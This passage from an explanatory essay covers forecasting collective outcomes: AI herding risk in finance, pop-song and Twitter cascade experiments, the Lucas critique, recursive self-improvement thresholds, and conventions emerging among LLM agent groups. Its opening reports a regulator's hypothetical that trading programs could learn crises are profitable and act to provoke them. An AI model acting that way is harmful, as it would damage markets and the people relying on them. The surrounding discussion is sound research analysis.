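The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025) that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. It compared this to the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis. Firms with similar models might take similar positions and then all sell at once under stress. The committee also considered the possibility that programs could learn that crises are profitable and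 act to make them more likely. It did not claim that AI had already caused such an event.

Dependence on a few suppliers is easier to measure. In a survey of British financial firms published by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in late 2024, the three most frequently named suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of those named for AI models and 73 per cent of those named for cloud computing. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found in an October 2025 report that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring such dependence and lacked comparable data. A firm may also not know which model its software supplier uses, so two firms that believe they have chosen differently could depend on the same one.

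Some evidence points the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the US Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models as the traders. Traders in these experiments receive private hints about an asset's value and can also see what others have done. The models relied on their own information more than people do, which suggests that they might produce fewer bubbles, but they could still follow the herd when instructed to maximise profit. The experiments mainly test whether traders copy each other, though, and models that ignored each other could still make the same mistake if they had learned from the same data.

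In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for waiting to see what would happen and called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed for AI. Such a test could expose many firms' systems to the same shock and measure their combined response.

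## Song charts, economic policy and AI progress: forecasting a collective outcome

A stress test can show that a certain shock would bring down several firms at once, but not when the next shock will come. Forecasters of other populations can also answer some questions about the outcome well but not others, however much they know about the members. An experiment on pop songs provides unusually clear evidence of this, because the researchers could repeat the process several times from the same starting point.

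### The Music Lab experiment

Hit songs are many times more successful than average ones, which suggests that they are much better, yet experts routinely fail to pick them in advance. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tried to explain how both could be true. They built a website, Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked for free. In two experiments between October 2004 and March 2005, they recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site popular with American teenagers. A student-radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the bands. (Visitors were less reliable on this point: 14 per cent said they had heard of a band that the researchers had made up.)

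The site assigned visitors to groups at random. About a fifth joined an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads and developed separately, so the researchers could compare eight histories with the same songs and the same kind of audience. In each experiment, each world had about 700 visitors and the independent group had about 1,400. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second showed them in a single column, sorted in the eight worlds from most to least downloaded, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

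Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, which showed how much this audience liked it without knowing what others had chosen. If the charts simply added up people's own preferences, every world's would match the independent group's apart from chance differences.

The charts in all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent chart in both experiments. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when one song has nearly everything. Inequality was even higher in the second experiment, which used a ranked list.

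The hits also differed from world to world. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in its share of downloads over all 28 pairs of worlds. Chance alone would produce some difference, since the first experiment recorded only about 17 downloads per song in each world. To find out how much, the researchers split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and this unpredictability was also greater in the second experiment.

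Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, finished first in one world and fortieth in another, according to Salganik's book *Bit by Bit* (2018). The average visitor listened to fewer than four of the 48 songs, so the counts probably mattered largely because they influenced which songs people listened to.

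More information about the songs or the listeners would not have removed this uncertainty, because both were effectively the same in every world. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each, because the audience changed as well as the layout. In the first experiment 36 per cent of visitors were female, compared with 74 per cent in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubted that this difference had much effect. They expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where people talk to each other and companies pay for publicity.

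A song can become popular because people believe it already is. In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) secretly inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then moved towards their false rankings, although the very best ones recovered their popularity in the long run.

### How much of a cascade's size is luck

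Events outside a laboratory can't be rerun, so it is hard to tell whether a forecast failed because the forecaster lacked information or because the outcome depended on luck. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these explanations in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* by studying cascades on Twitter, in which users repost a link to their followers, some of whom repost it again.

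They collected 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language sites, and tried to predict how many reposts each post would get using only information available beforehand. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

The link's content had almost no predictive value, with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave an R² of nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of reposts of the user's last 200 posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data. Further details, such as whether the post matched the user's usual topic, made no appreciable difference. Past success alone predicted almost as well as all the variables together.

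Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the rest was luck. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since an unmeasured factor could have mattered. They therefore simulated an artificial network of 7 million users, about which they knew everything. Each item had a reproduction number, the average number of new people each sharer passes it to. They ran 8 billion cascades, including 1,000 from every starting point, to see how much the results varied when everything else stayed the same.

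When all items were equally infectious, a perfectly informed forecaster could achieve an R² of about 0.93 under conditions similar to Twitter's. When the reproduction number averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15 per cent between items, the limit fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew each item's exact value, probably because the more infectious items produce larger and more erratic cascades. R² also fell when the forecaster's estimates of the reproduction number were less accurate. For a reproduction number of 0.3, it dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

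These limits come from a simplified model that leaves out, for example, people's limited attention. R² also depends heavily on a few enormous cascades, so forecasts might score better on another measure. But a different model gives similar results. Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes*, studied simulated agents who choose between two options and influence their neighbours. On average, facts known in advance explained 32 per cent of the variation in cascade size on random networks, and 46 per cent on networks where a few agents have very many connections.

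### Three things to forecast

When forecasters can't predict a particular outcome, such as which song will win, they can often still predict a distribution, such as how unequal the chart will be or how often a link gets more than 100 reposts. They can often also predict a tipping condition, meaning what has to be true before a large cascade can happen.

In a hypothetical market, two equally good songs start with one download each. Every new visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. The first visitor gives one song two of the three downloads, so the next visitor picks that song with a probability of two-thirds. Each song's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

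Nobody could predict which song will win more accurately than by tossing a coin. However, a forecaster can say that the leading song will end up with 75 per cent of downloads on average, and with more than 60 per cent in four markets out of five. If visitors ignored the counts and picked at random, both songs would end up near 50 per cent. The inequality is predictable because people respond to each other by the same rule in every market, whereas which song wins depends on a few accidental early choices.

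The winner becomes easier to predict once the market has started. The first visitor moves a song's share from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33, but the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. Many impressive predictions about social media rely on early results. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking" and excluded it because it predicts only that what is succeeding today will succeed tomorrow. Such predictions can help a company decide how much to spend on advertising a product, but not which product to make.

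The tipping condition is easiest to see in a chain of sharing. Suppose each person who receives a link passes it to a random number of others, R on average. In a very large population where anyone can reach anyone, the standard mathematics of epidemics gives these results.

| R | Chance that the link takes off | Share of the population reached if it does | Average number of people reached if it doesn't |
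|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | – | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0% | – | 10 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 18% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 58% | 3 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 80% | 2 |

When R is below 1, each round of sharing is smaller on average than the one before, so the chain dies out. When R is above 1, the chain can still die out early by chance. With an R of 1.5, for example, the first person passes the link to nobody 22 per cent of the time. Someone who knew R exactly could say that links with an R of 0.9 never take off, that 58 per cent of links with an R of 1.5 do, and that each of those reaches 58 per cent of the population. But they could predict whether a particular link with an R of 1.5 will take off only slightly better than chance.

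The table also shows that the average size of failed cascades grows as the tipping point approaches, from 2 people at R = 0.5 to 10 at R = 0.9. A platform could notice this warning sign before any link had spread widely. The magnet's average spin gave no such warning because it stayed at zero until the transition, so choosing the right quantity to measure can matter as much as measuring it precisely.

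Average outcomes on Twitter can be easier to predict than particular ones. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier study whose predictions explained only about a third of the variation in the size of individual cascades. Its average predicted sizes, however, closely matched the average actual sizes, with an R² of about 0.98. Similarly, before the Flash Crash, an analyst might have recognised that the market was fragile without being able to predict the minute it would fall.

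### The Lucas critique

Even a good forecast of a distribution or a tipping point depends on people continuing to respond as they did when the forecaster studied them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments are often not justified in assuming this. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (Uneasy Money, 2013) explains that policymakers cannot rely on a statistical relationship between two economic variables to persist once they adopt a policy to exploit it. Lucas acknowledged that his main point was not entirely new, but he explained it so well that economists named it after him.

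His argument drew on a dispute about unemployment and inflation. Low unemployment had tended to go with high inflation, and many economists thought governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps replied that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. A firm that sees the price of its product rise unexpectedly may think demand has increased and hire more people. If everyone expects prices to rise, wages rise too, and the firm has no reason to hire more people.

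Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows this rule:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For years inflation has varied a little around 2 per cent, and everyone has expected 2 per cent. An economist who studies the data will find that unemployment equals 6 − 0.5 × inflation. The equation fits the data perfectly and implies that the government could reduce unemployment to 3 per cent by accepting inflation of 6 per cent.

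| Situation | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment forecast from the old data | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| New policy, first year | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| New policy, once people expect it | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Sudden return to the old policy | 2% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

The policy works at first, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Once people expect the higher inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent. Going back to low inflation then raises it to 7 per cent until expectations adjust. More data from the old period would not have helped, because expected inflation hardly changed then.

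The usual reply is to model what stays fixed. In this example, the numbers 5 and 0.5 do not change with the policy, and neither does people's tendency to learn from what they see. A model built from these would correctly forecast all four rows. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* applies this idea to two existing models of the American economy by simulating different policies for money supply growth while letting people's expectations adjust to each.

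This reply depends on choosing the right things to hold fixed. That paper assumes rational expectations, roughly that people use all available information and make no systematic mistakes, which is a strong assumption about real households. The 0.5 could also change if firms that had lived through high inflation stopped reacting to price rises. Keynesian economists also questioned whether changed expectations really explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. The logic of the critique is sound, but how much and how fast people will adapt is an empirical question in each case.

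### Extending the trend in AI progress

Anyone forecasting AI progress faces a similar choice between extending an aggregate trend and building a forecast from its components. One common aggregate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Another is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's time horizons measure agents working alone, so extending their trend does not predict what a population of agents will do.

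Extending a trend is useful because the past trend already includes the effects of obstacles and feedback that nobody has measured separately. But, as Lucas argued about economic policy, a pattern in past data may not hold when the conditions behind it change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- or threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If shortages of electricity, money or public support slowed this growth, the old trend in capabilities might not continue.

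Companies would also adapt to the loss of computing power, so a forecaster could not simply subtract it. There is evidence that new algorithms have helped most in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because companies expected to have ever more computing power and looked for algorithms that would use it. If they expected less computing power, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that need less.

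### Gains that shrink at bottlenecks

Forecasts built up from components can also go wrong, by assuming that a gain on one task carries over to the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this assumption with data on more than 100,000 software developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI use it privately.

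The first generation of tools completed lines as the developer typed, the second wrote code alongside the developer, and the third worked on a task without supervision. Developers who had adopted all three increased their commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent. The effect was much larger at earlier stages of the work than at later ones.

| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
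|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

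Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release, and AI output is a poor substitute for that work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one can more easily replace the other. The estimate here is 0.25. As an illustration, suppose one stage of production combines code and human review in the standard formula with that elasticity, giving both equal weight:

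output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × review⁻³)^(−1/3).

Code, review and output all start at 1. If review stays the same, doubling code raises output by 21 per cent, increasing code by 180 per cent raises it by 24 per cent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. Doubling both code and review would double output. Once code is plentiful, nearly all further progress has to come from faster review.

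The study is observational, so some other difference between adopters and non-adopters could explain part of the gain, although the researchers found no such difference in the groups' activity before adoption. They could not measure software quality directly, and their data mostly leave out software companies write for their own use. New apps may also need time to find users.

A 180 per cent gain in coding may not always produce a 30 per cent gain in releases, because that relationship comes from a period in which people reviewed nearly everything. Companies have reason to move staff to review or to automate it, which could quickly ease the bottleneck. A forecast would need to model this response.

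### Gains that feed back

Gains can also grow if AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or progress may depend on something that AI cannot supply.

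Their model follows one loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress in AI accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch index. Past data suggest that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining number, the gain in research effort per point, so they worked out how large it would have to be.

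The answer is about 15 per cent. At that level, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points of capability, which raises research effort by 1 per cent. That is enough to support another 1 per cent improvement, so the loop works like a chain of sharing with R at exactly 1.

For comparison, engineers at the AI company Anthropic estimated in 2026 that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly found any gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. On these figures, each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original. Feedback could therefore already add a lot to progress without sustaining itself.

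That conclusion is fragile. The 15 per cent threshold depends on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of a tenfold annual gain across the whole training process. Using 10 instead of 3 in the same calculation lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than assumed, the return to it is lower and the threshold is higher. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

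Bottlenecks can also limit feedback. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI helps improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by 45 per cent, and even unlimited improvement to it could not reduce the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls unless AI begins to help with the other process. They also think AI may accelerate at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, well before it does so at most other work.

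This threshold is a tipping condition, like the reproduction number of a cascade. Researchers can use it to decide what to measure, but not to predict when a company would cross it or which would do so first. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff and computing power, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. They also suggest that future models treat automation as a choice, since companies will decide which research tasks to automate partly based on where the bottlenecks are.

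## AI agents that settle on a shared word

Researchers can sometimes get a full record of how each member of a population of AI agents would respond to every situation, which forecasters of songs, economies and AI progress never have. They have put copies of a language model into a simple game and recorded how the model chooses in every situation the game can produce. They could then compare those records with the behaviour of whole groups of copies.

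### The naming game

The naming game models how a population comes to share a convention, such as a name for an object, with nobody in charge. *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (2008) describes the classic version, in which every player keeps a list of possible names. A randomly chosen speaker says a name from their own list to a randomly chosen hearer. If the hearer's list contains that name, both players delete all their other names. Otherwise, the hearer adds it.

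Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for AI agents, usually in groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each round, a program picks two agents at random and sends each a prompt, the text that the model responds to. The prompt lists the available names, which are single letters, in random order. It also includes the scoring rule, under which both players gain 100 points if they choose the same name and lose 50 if they choose different ones, and a record of the agent's last five games, with both players' choices. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice. The program then updates both agents' records and picks another pair.

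The prompt describes a game between two players. It doesn't mention a population or a change of partner, and no player earns points for agreement across the group.

Even so, groups choosing among ten letters settled on a single one with all four models that Flint Ashery and colleagues tried: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model except Llama 2, they agreed within 15 population rounds. An agent plays once or twice per round on average. Groups of 200 agreed too, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated the game with other models and found that the groups that agreed did so 2 to 28 times faster than players following the classic rules. With one small model, the group failed to agree in one of three runs.

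### A favourite that no agent had at the start

All the letters are equally good, so groups should settle on each about equally often, but they settled on some much more often than others. Sometimes the cause is the model's own bias towards one letter. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A in their first game, and their groups always settled on A.

To test whether this was the only explanation, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave the models just two letters to choose from, Q and M. They asked each model for thousands of first choices, made with an empty memory, and found no statistically significant preference. They then ran 40 groups for each model.

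| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*, a preference that appears in the group's results even though the agents show none when tested alone. The evidence is very strong for the three Llama models. It is weak for Claude, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8 per cent of the time.

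The last two columns of the table come from a test of how firmly a group holds its convention. Every agent started with a memory full of successful games with the same letter, except for a few "committed" agents that always chose the other letter. The rest kept to their convention until the number of committed agents reached a critical value, at which the whole group switched.

In laboratory experiments with people, the critical share is about 25 per cent. For AI agents it ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on both the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started in complete agreement on Q abandoned it without any committed agents, much as the magnet's opposed state disappears when the outside bias is strong enough. The numbers are rough, because they rest on ten runs for each test and only three for Llama 3, but they make it doubtful that a single critical share would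 hold for all AI agents.

### How a lopsided reaction produces a favourite

The bias comes from how agents react to the outcome of each game. After its first game, a Llama 3.1 agent repeats its letter 99 per cent of the time if the two agents matched, and switches to its partner's letter 97 per cent of the time if they did not. At this stage, it treats the two letters almost alike.

The difference appears in the third game. After two mismatches, in which it played M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chooses M with a probability of 85 per cent. An agent with the mirror-image history, Q against M and then M against Q, chooses Q with a probability of only 45 per cent.

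A simplified game shows how much this can matter. Agents' first choices are evenly split between Q and M. They remember only their last round and always repeat a letter that matched. After a mismatch, the agent that played Q switches to M 85 per cent of the time, and the one that played M switches to Q 45 per cent of the time.

If 100 agents each play one game, half playing M and half Q, about 25 fall into each of the four combinations of word played and word met. In the next game, all 25 who played M and met M choose M, as do 55 per cent of those who played M and met Q (about 14) and 85 per cent of those who played Q and met M (about 21), for a total of 60. The share choosing M rises to about 70 per cent after two games each, 90 per cent after five and 99 per cent after ten. If agents switched equally readily in both directions, the share would stay at 50 per cent on average and only chance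 would decide which word won.

The size of the group matters as well. A mismatch shifts the balance only if both agents choose the same letter next. Both choose M with a probability of 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.47 and both choose Q with a probability of 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.07, so M gains an agent about seven times as often as it loses one. Let r be the ratio of losses to gains, here 0.144, and p the probability that an agent's first choice is M. The standard mathematics of a gambler who plays until ruined or rich then gives, for a group of N agents,

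chance that M wins = (1 − (1 − p + pr)^N) / (1 − r^N).

| Agents in the group | Neutral first choice, strongly lopsided reaction (85% and 45%) | Neutral first choice, slightly lopsided reaction (51% and 50%) | First choice 70% for Q, strongly lopsided reaction towards M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 69% | 50% | 46% |
| 3 | 82% | 51% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99% | 54% | 95% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 88% | almost 100% |
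| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In a pair, the first choices often match, which settles the game before either agent has to react to a mismatch. In a large group, some mismatches are nearly certain, and their effects add up. A difference of one percentage point in how readily agents switch has no visible effect among ten agents but decides the outcome among a thousand. In the last column, individual agents prefer Q, as do most pairs, but groups of three or more usually settle on M.

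### What changes with the size of the group

Real models show all of these patterns. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, used four models: Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1. Agents chose between two words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", instead of between letters. The researchers used eleven such pairs and ran 1,000 groups of 24 agents for each model and pair.

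Interaction sometimes amplified the agents' individual preferences. Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" in their first choice, and their groups chose "Mexican" far more consistently. Interaction sometimes created a preference as well. GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". It could also reverse a preference, as when Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" but their groups settled on "gay". In the classic naming game, giving players a fixed preference produces only amplification.

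Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Replacing one model with another whose individual agents give similar answers could therefore reverse the convention a group reaches.

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 60 per cent of groups of three settled on "African", compared with 72 per cent of groups of ten, 98 per cent of groups of 100 and effectively all groups of 1,000. A tester who tried only groups of ten would have reported a moderate preference for "African" and missed that a large deployment would effectively always settle on it. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for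 Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

Llama's preference for "straight" also changed with size, reversing in groups of six or more agents but not in smaller groups. Flint and colleagues' explanation for such changes is that first choices matter most in small groups, where a word that gets slightly ahead by chance soon fills most agents' memories. In large groups, lucky starts cancel out, and the winner depends on how agents react over many games.

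When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", or between "old" and "young", some large populations never settled on one word during the simulation.

Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", by which they mean only that a group's choice differs from its members' preferences. The game has no right answer, and a group that settles on "African" has harmed nobody. The term would mislead readers who took it to mean that the groups had acted against human values.

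### Predicting the group from a single agent

Running a large language model for every choice in a population of 10,000 would be infeasible, so Flint and colleagues recorded the model's *policy*, the probability that it chooses each word in every possible state of its memory. A game between two words has four possible results, since each player can choose either word. A memory of up to five games can therefore be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. The researchers presented each state to the model and read off the probabilities it assigned to the two words. Each simulated agent then looked up the probability for its current memory. According to Quadir's announcement for City St George's, University of London, this made it possible to study groups of up to a million.

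The shortcut works only if answers drawn from the list match the model's own. The preprint of the same paper (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports a check on Phi-4 with a shorter memory. For each of 64 memory states, the researchers compared the recorded probability with 1,000 answers from the model. Four differed significantly, when chance alone would produce about three. In three further comparisons, groups of live models chose each word about as often as the simulated groups did.

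For very large populations, the researchers replaced the simulation with a mean-field equation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The left side is the rate at which that share changes. The term −x_k subtracts the agents that leave state k when they next play, because each game changes an agent's memory. The sums add the agents that enter state k. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that this meeting puts the first agent in state k. For example, if two agents with empty memories each choose M half the time, the probability that the first ends up remembering "played M, met Q" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent whose memory is already full of one word and who matches on it again is counted as leaving state k and returning to it at once.

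In the simplified game with 85 and 45 per cent, all this reduces to a single equation for m, the share of agents about to choose M:

dm/dt = 0.4 × m × (1 − m).

Nothing changes if everybody chooses M or everybody chooses Q. But if almost everybody chooses Q and a few choose M, the right side is positive and M spreads, so agreement on Q is unstable. With the real policies, Flint and colleagues found that in most cases agreement was stable on only one word, or it was stable on both and the starting point determined which one the group reached. For Llama with "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, so large groups never settled.

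The usual test of a model's bias is to request one answer without any history. This measures only one of the 1,365 probabilities and misses collective bias completely. Adding a second game can mislead. Llama 3.1 agents choose M 48.7 per cent of the time in their second game, so a forecast based on that figure would be Q, but all 40 groups settled on M. The complete policy, which also comes from questioning one model, does predict what the group will do.

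Some public descriptions of this research are therefore too strong. Quadir writes that no amount of testing single agents will reveal such outcomes. In *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, a City St George's press release about the earlier experiment, Flint Ashery says that "what they do together can't be reduced to what they do alone". Both claims are true of an agent's first choice but false of its full policy, because Flint and his colleagues derived the group's behaviour from that policy.

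Baronchelli, the senior researcher on both papers, sums up the findings with Anderson's phrase "more is different". The experiments support the phrase in that adding up the agents' individual behaviour fails to predict the group's, and fails in different ways at different group sizes. They don't support strong emergence. They come closer to supporting the first practical approach described at the start, which is to measure the parts in context and then compute the whole. C. D. Broad would have let the investigator study a part "in other wholes", but here the researchers didn't need another whole, because they could write a group's history into a single agent's prompt.

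That success depends on the game being small. With ten words instead of two, a game has 100 possible results and a memory of five games has about 10 billion states, far too many to test one by one. When agents can write freely to each other, nobody can list the states, and running the group may be the only way to find out what it will do. Flint and colleagues tried a version in which agents added short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that grew with group size, but the cost limited how many agents they could simulate, and they have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

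Each group also consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) has since reused the recorded policies for agents arranged in networks. Groups that mix models remain largely unstudied in this game. The models are also old now, so the particular words and thresholds may not carry over to current models.

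### Had the models already read about the game?

Language models learn from text that includes decades of research on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents in the first experiment may have been reproducing results from that research. They gave the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that everyone would agree, but less reliably. An observer could not distinguish an agent that acts on such knowledge from one that works out a convention for itself.

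Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code makes agreement trivial, because after a match it reduces an agent's list to the winning word. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this rule is standard in the naming game, and that because it favours neither word, it cannot explain collective bias. The later study doesn't depend on the rule, since its agents forget only their oldest game.

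On training data, the reply notes that the models seemed to misunderstand the experiment. When the researchers asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, every answer was "one player". Almost all research on the naming game concerns populations, so the models do not appear to have recognised the game. An agent that stuck to the first word that worked would also make general agreement harder, because different pairs start with different words.

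This only partly answers the objection. An agent needs very little knowledge to help a group agree. It can repeat what works and copy its partner when something fails, and a model could easily have learned both habits from its training text. Flint Ashery and colleagues also cite the committed minorities, arguing that an agent following the textbook would keep to an established convention. But an agent that copies its recent partners would also give way to a committed minority, so this evidence does not clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

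Their better argument that the models were not recalling past experiments is that no paper on coordination games could have taught them that M should beat Q, or that "her" should win among Qwen agents and "his" among Llama agents. Collective bias also appeared when the researchers replaced the letters with random strings of characters. Training probably does shape the lopsided reactions that produce the bias, and Flint and colleagues list it among the likely causes, but that is different from recalling how an experiment ended.

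The dispute matters little for predicting these groups, because a recorded policy gives the same forecast wherever the model learned it. It matters more for using AI agents as stand-ins for people, or for extending the results to tasks that no training text describes. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on an entirely new game, or examining their internal workings for signs of recall, but consider neither method settled. They add that a similar problem arises with people, because economics students, who have read the theory, are more likely than others to reach the outcomes it predicts.

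## Opinions and posts spreading among AI agents

An agent in the naming game sees only its own last few rounds. In other settings, an agent may see much more of its group before it acts, such as everyone's opinions or how many accounts have shared a post. If researchers can measure how one agent responds to that information, they may be able to calculate what a whole group will do without running the group.

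### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested whether agents follow a majority when they gain nothing by it. The researchers randomly gave each agent in a group one of two opinions, with no information that favoured either. At each step, a program picked one agent, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and asked it to choose one of the two.

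Most models followed the majority anyway. In groups of 50, agents based on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, within about ten choices per agent. Agents based on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. The researchers also measured the agents' response functions. For nine of the ten models, the function had the same shape as an atom's in the magnet, with the average opinion m in place of the average spin:

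probability of the first opinion = 1/(1 + e^(−2bm)).

The number b measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When b is zero, they choose at random. For most models, b fell as the group grew.

Larger groups also need a higher b to become unanimous. When everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with probability 1/(1 + e^(2b)). At b = 2 this is 1.8 per cent, so a group of 50 has about one dissenter at a time and soon has none. A group of 1,000 has around 20, and they would all have to rejoin the majority before anyone else left it. Unanimity requires a b of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

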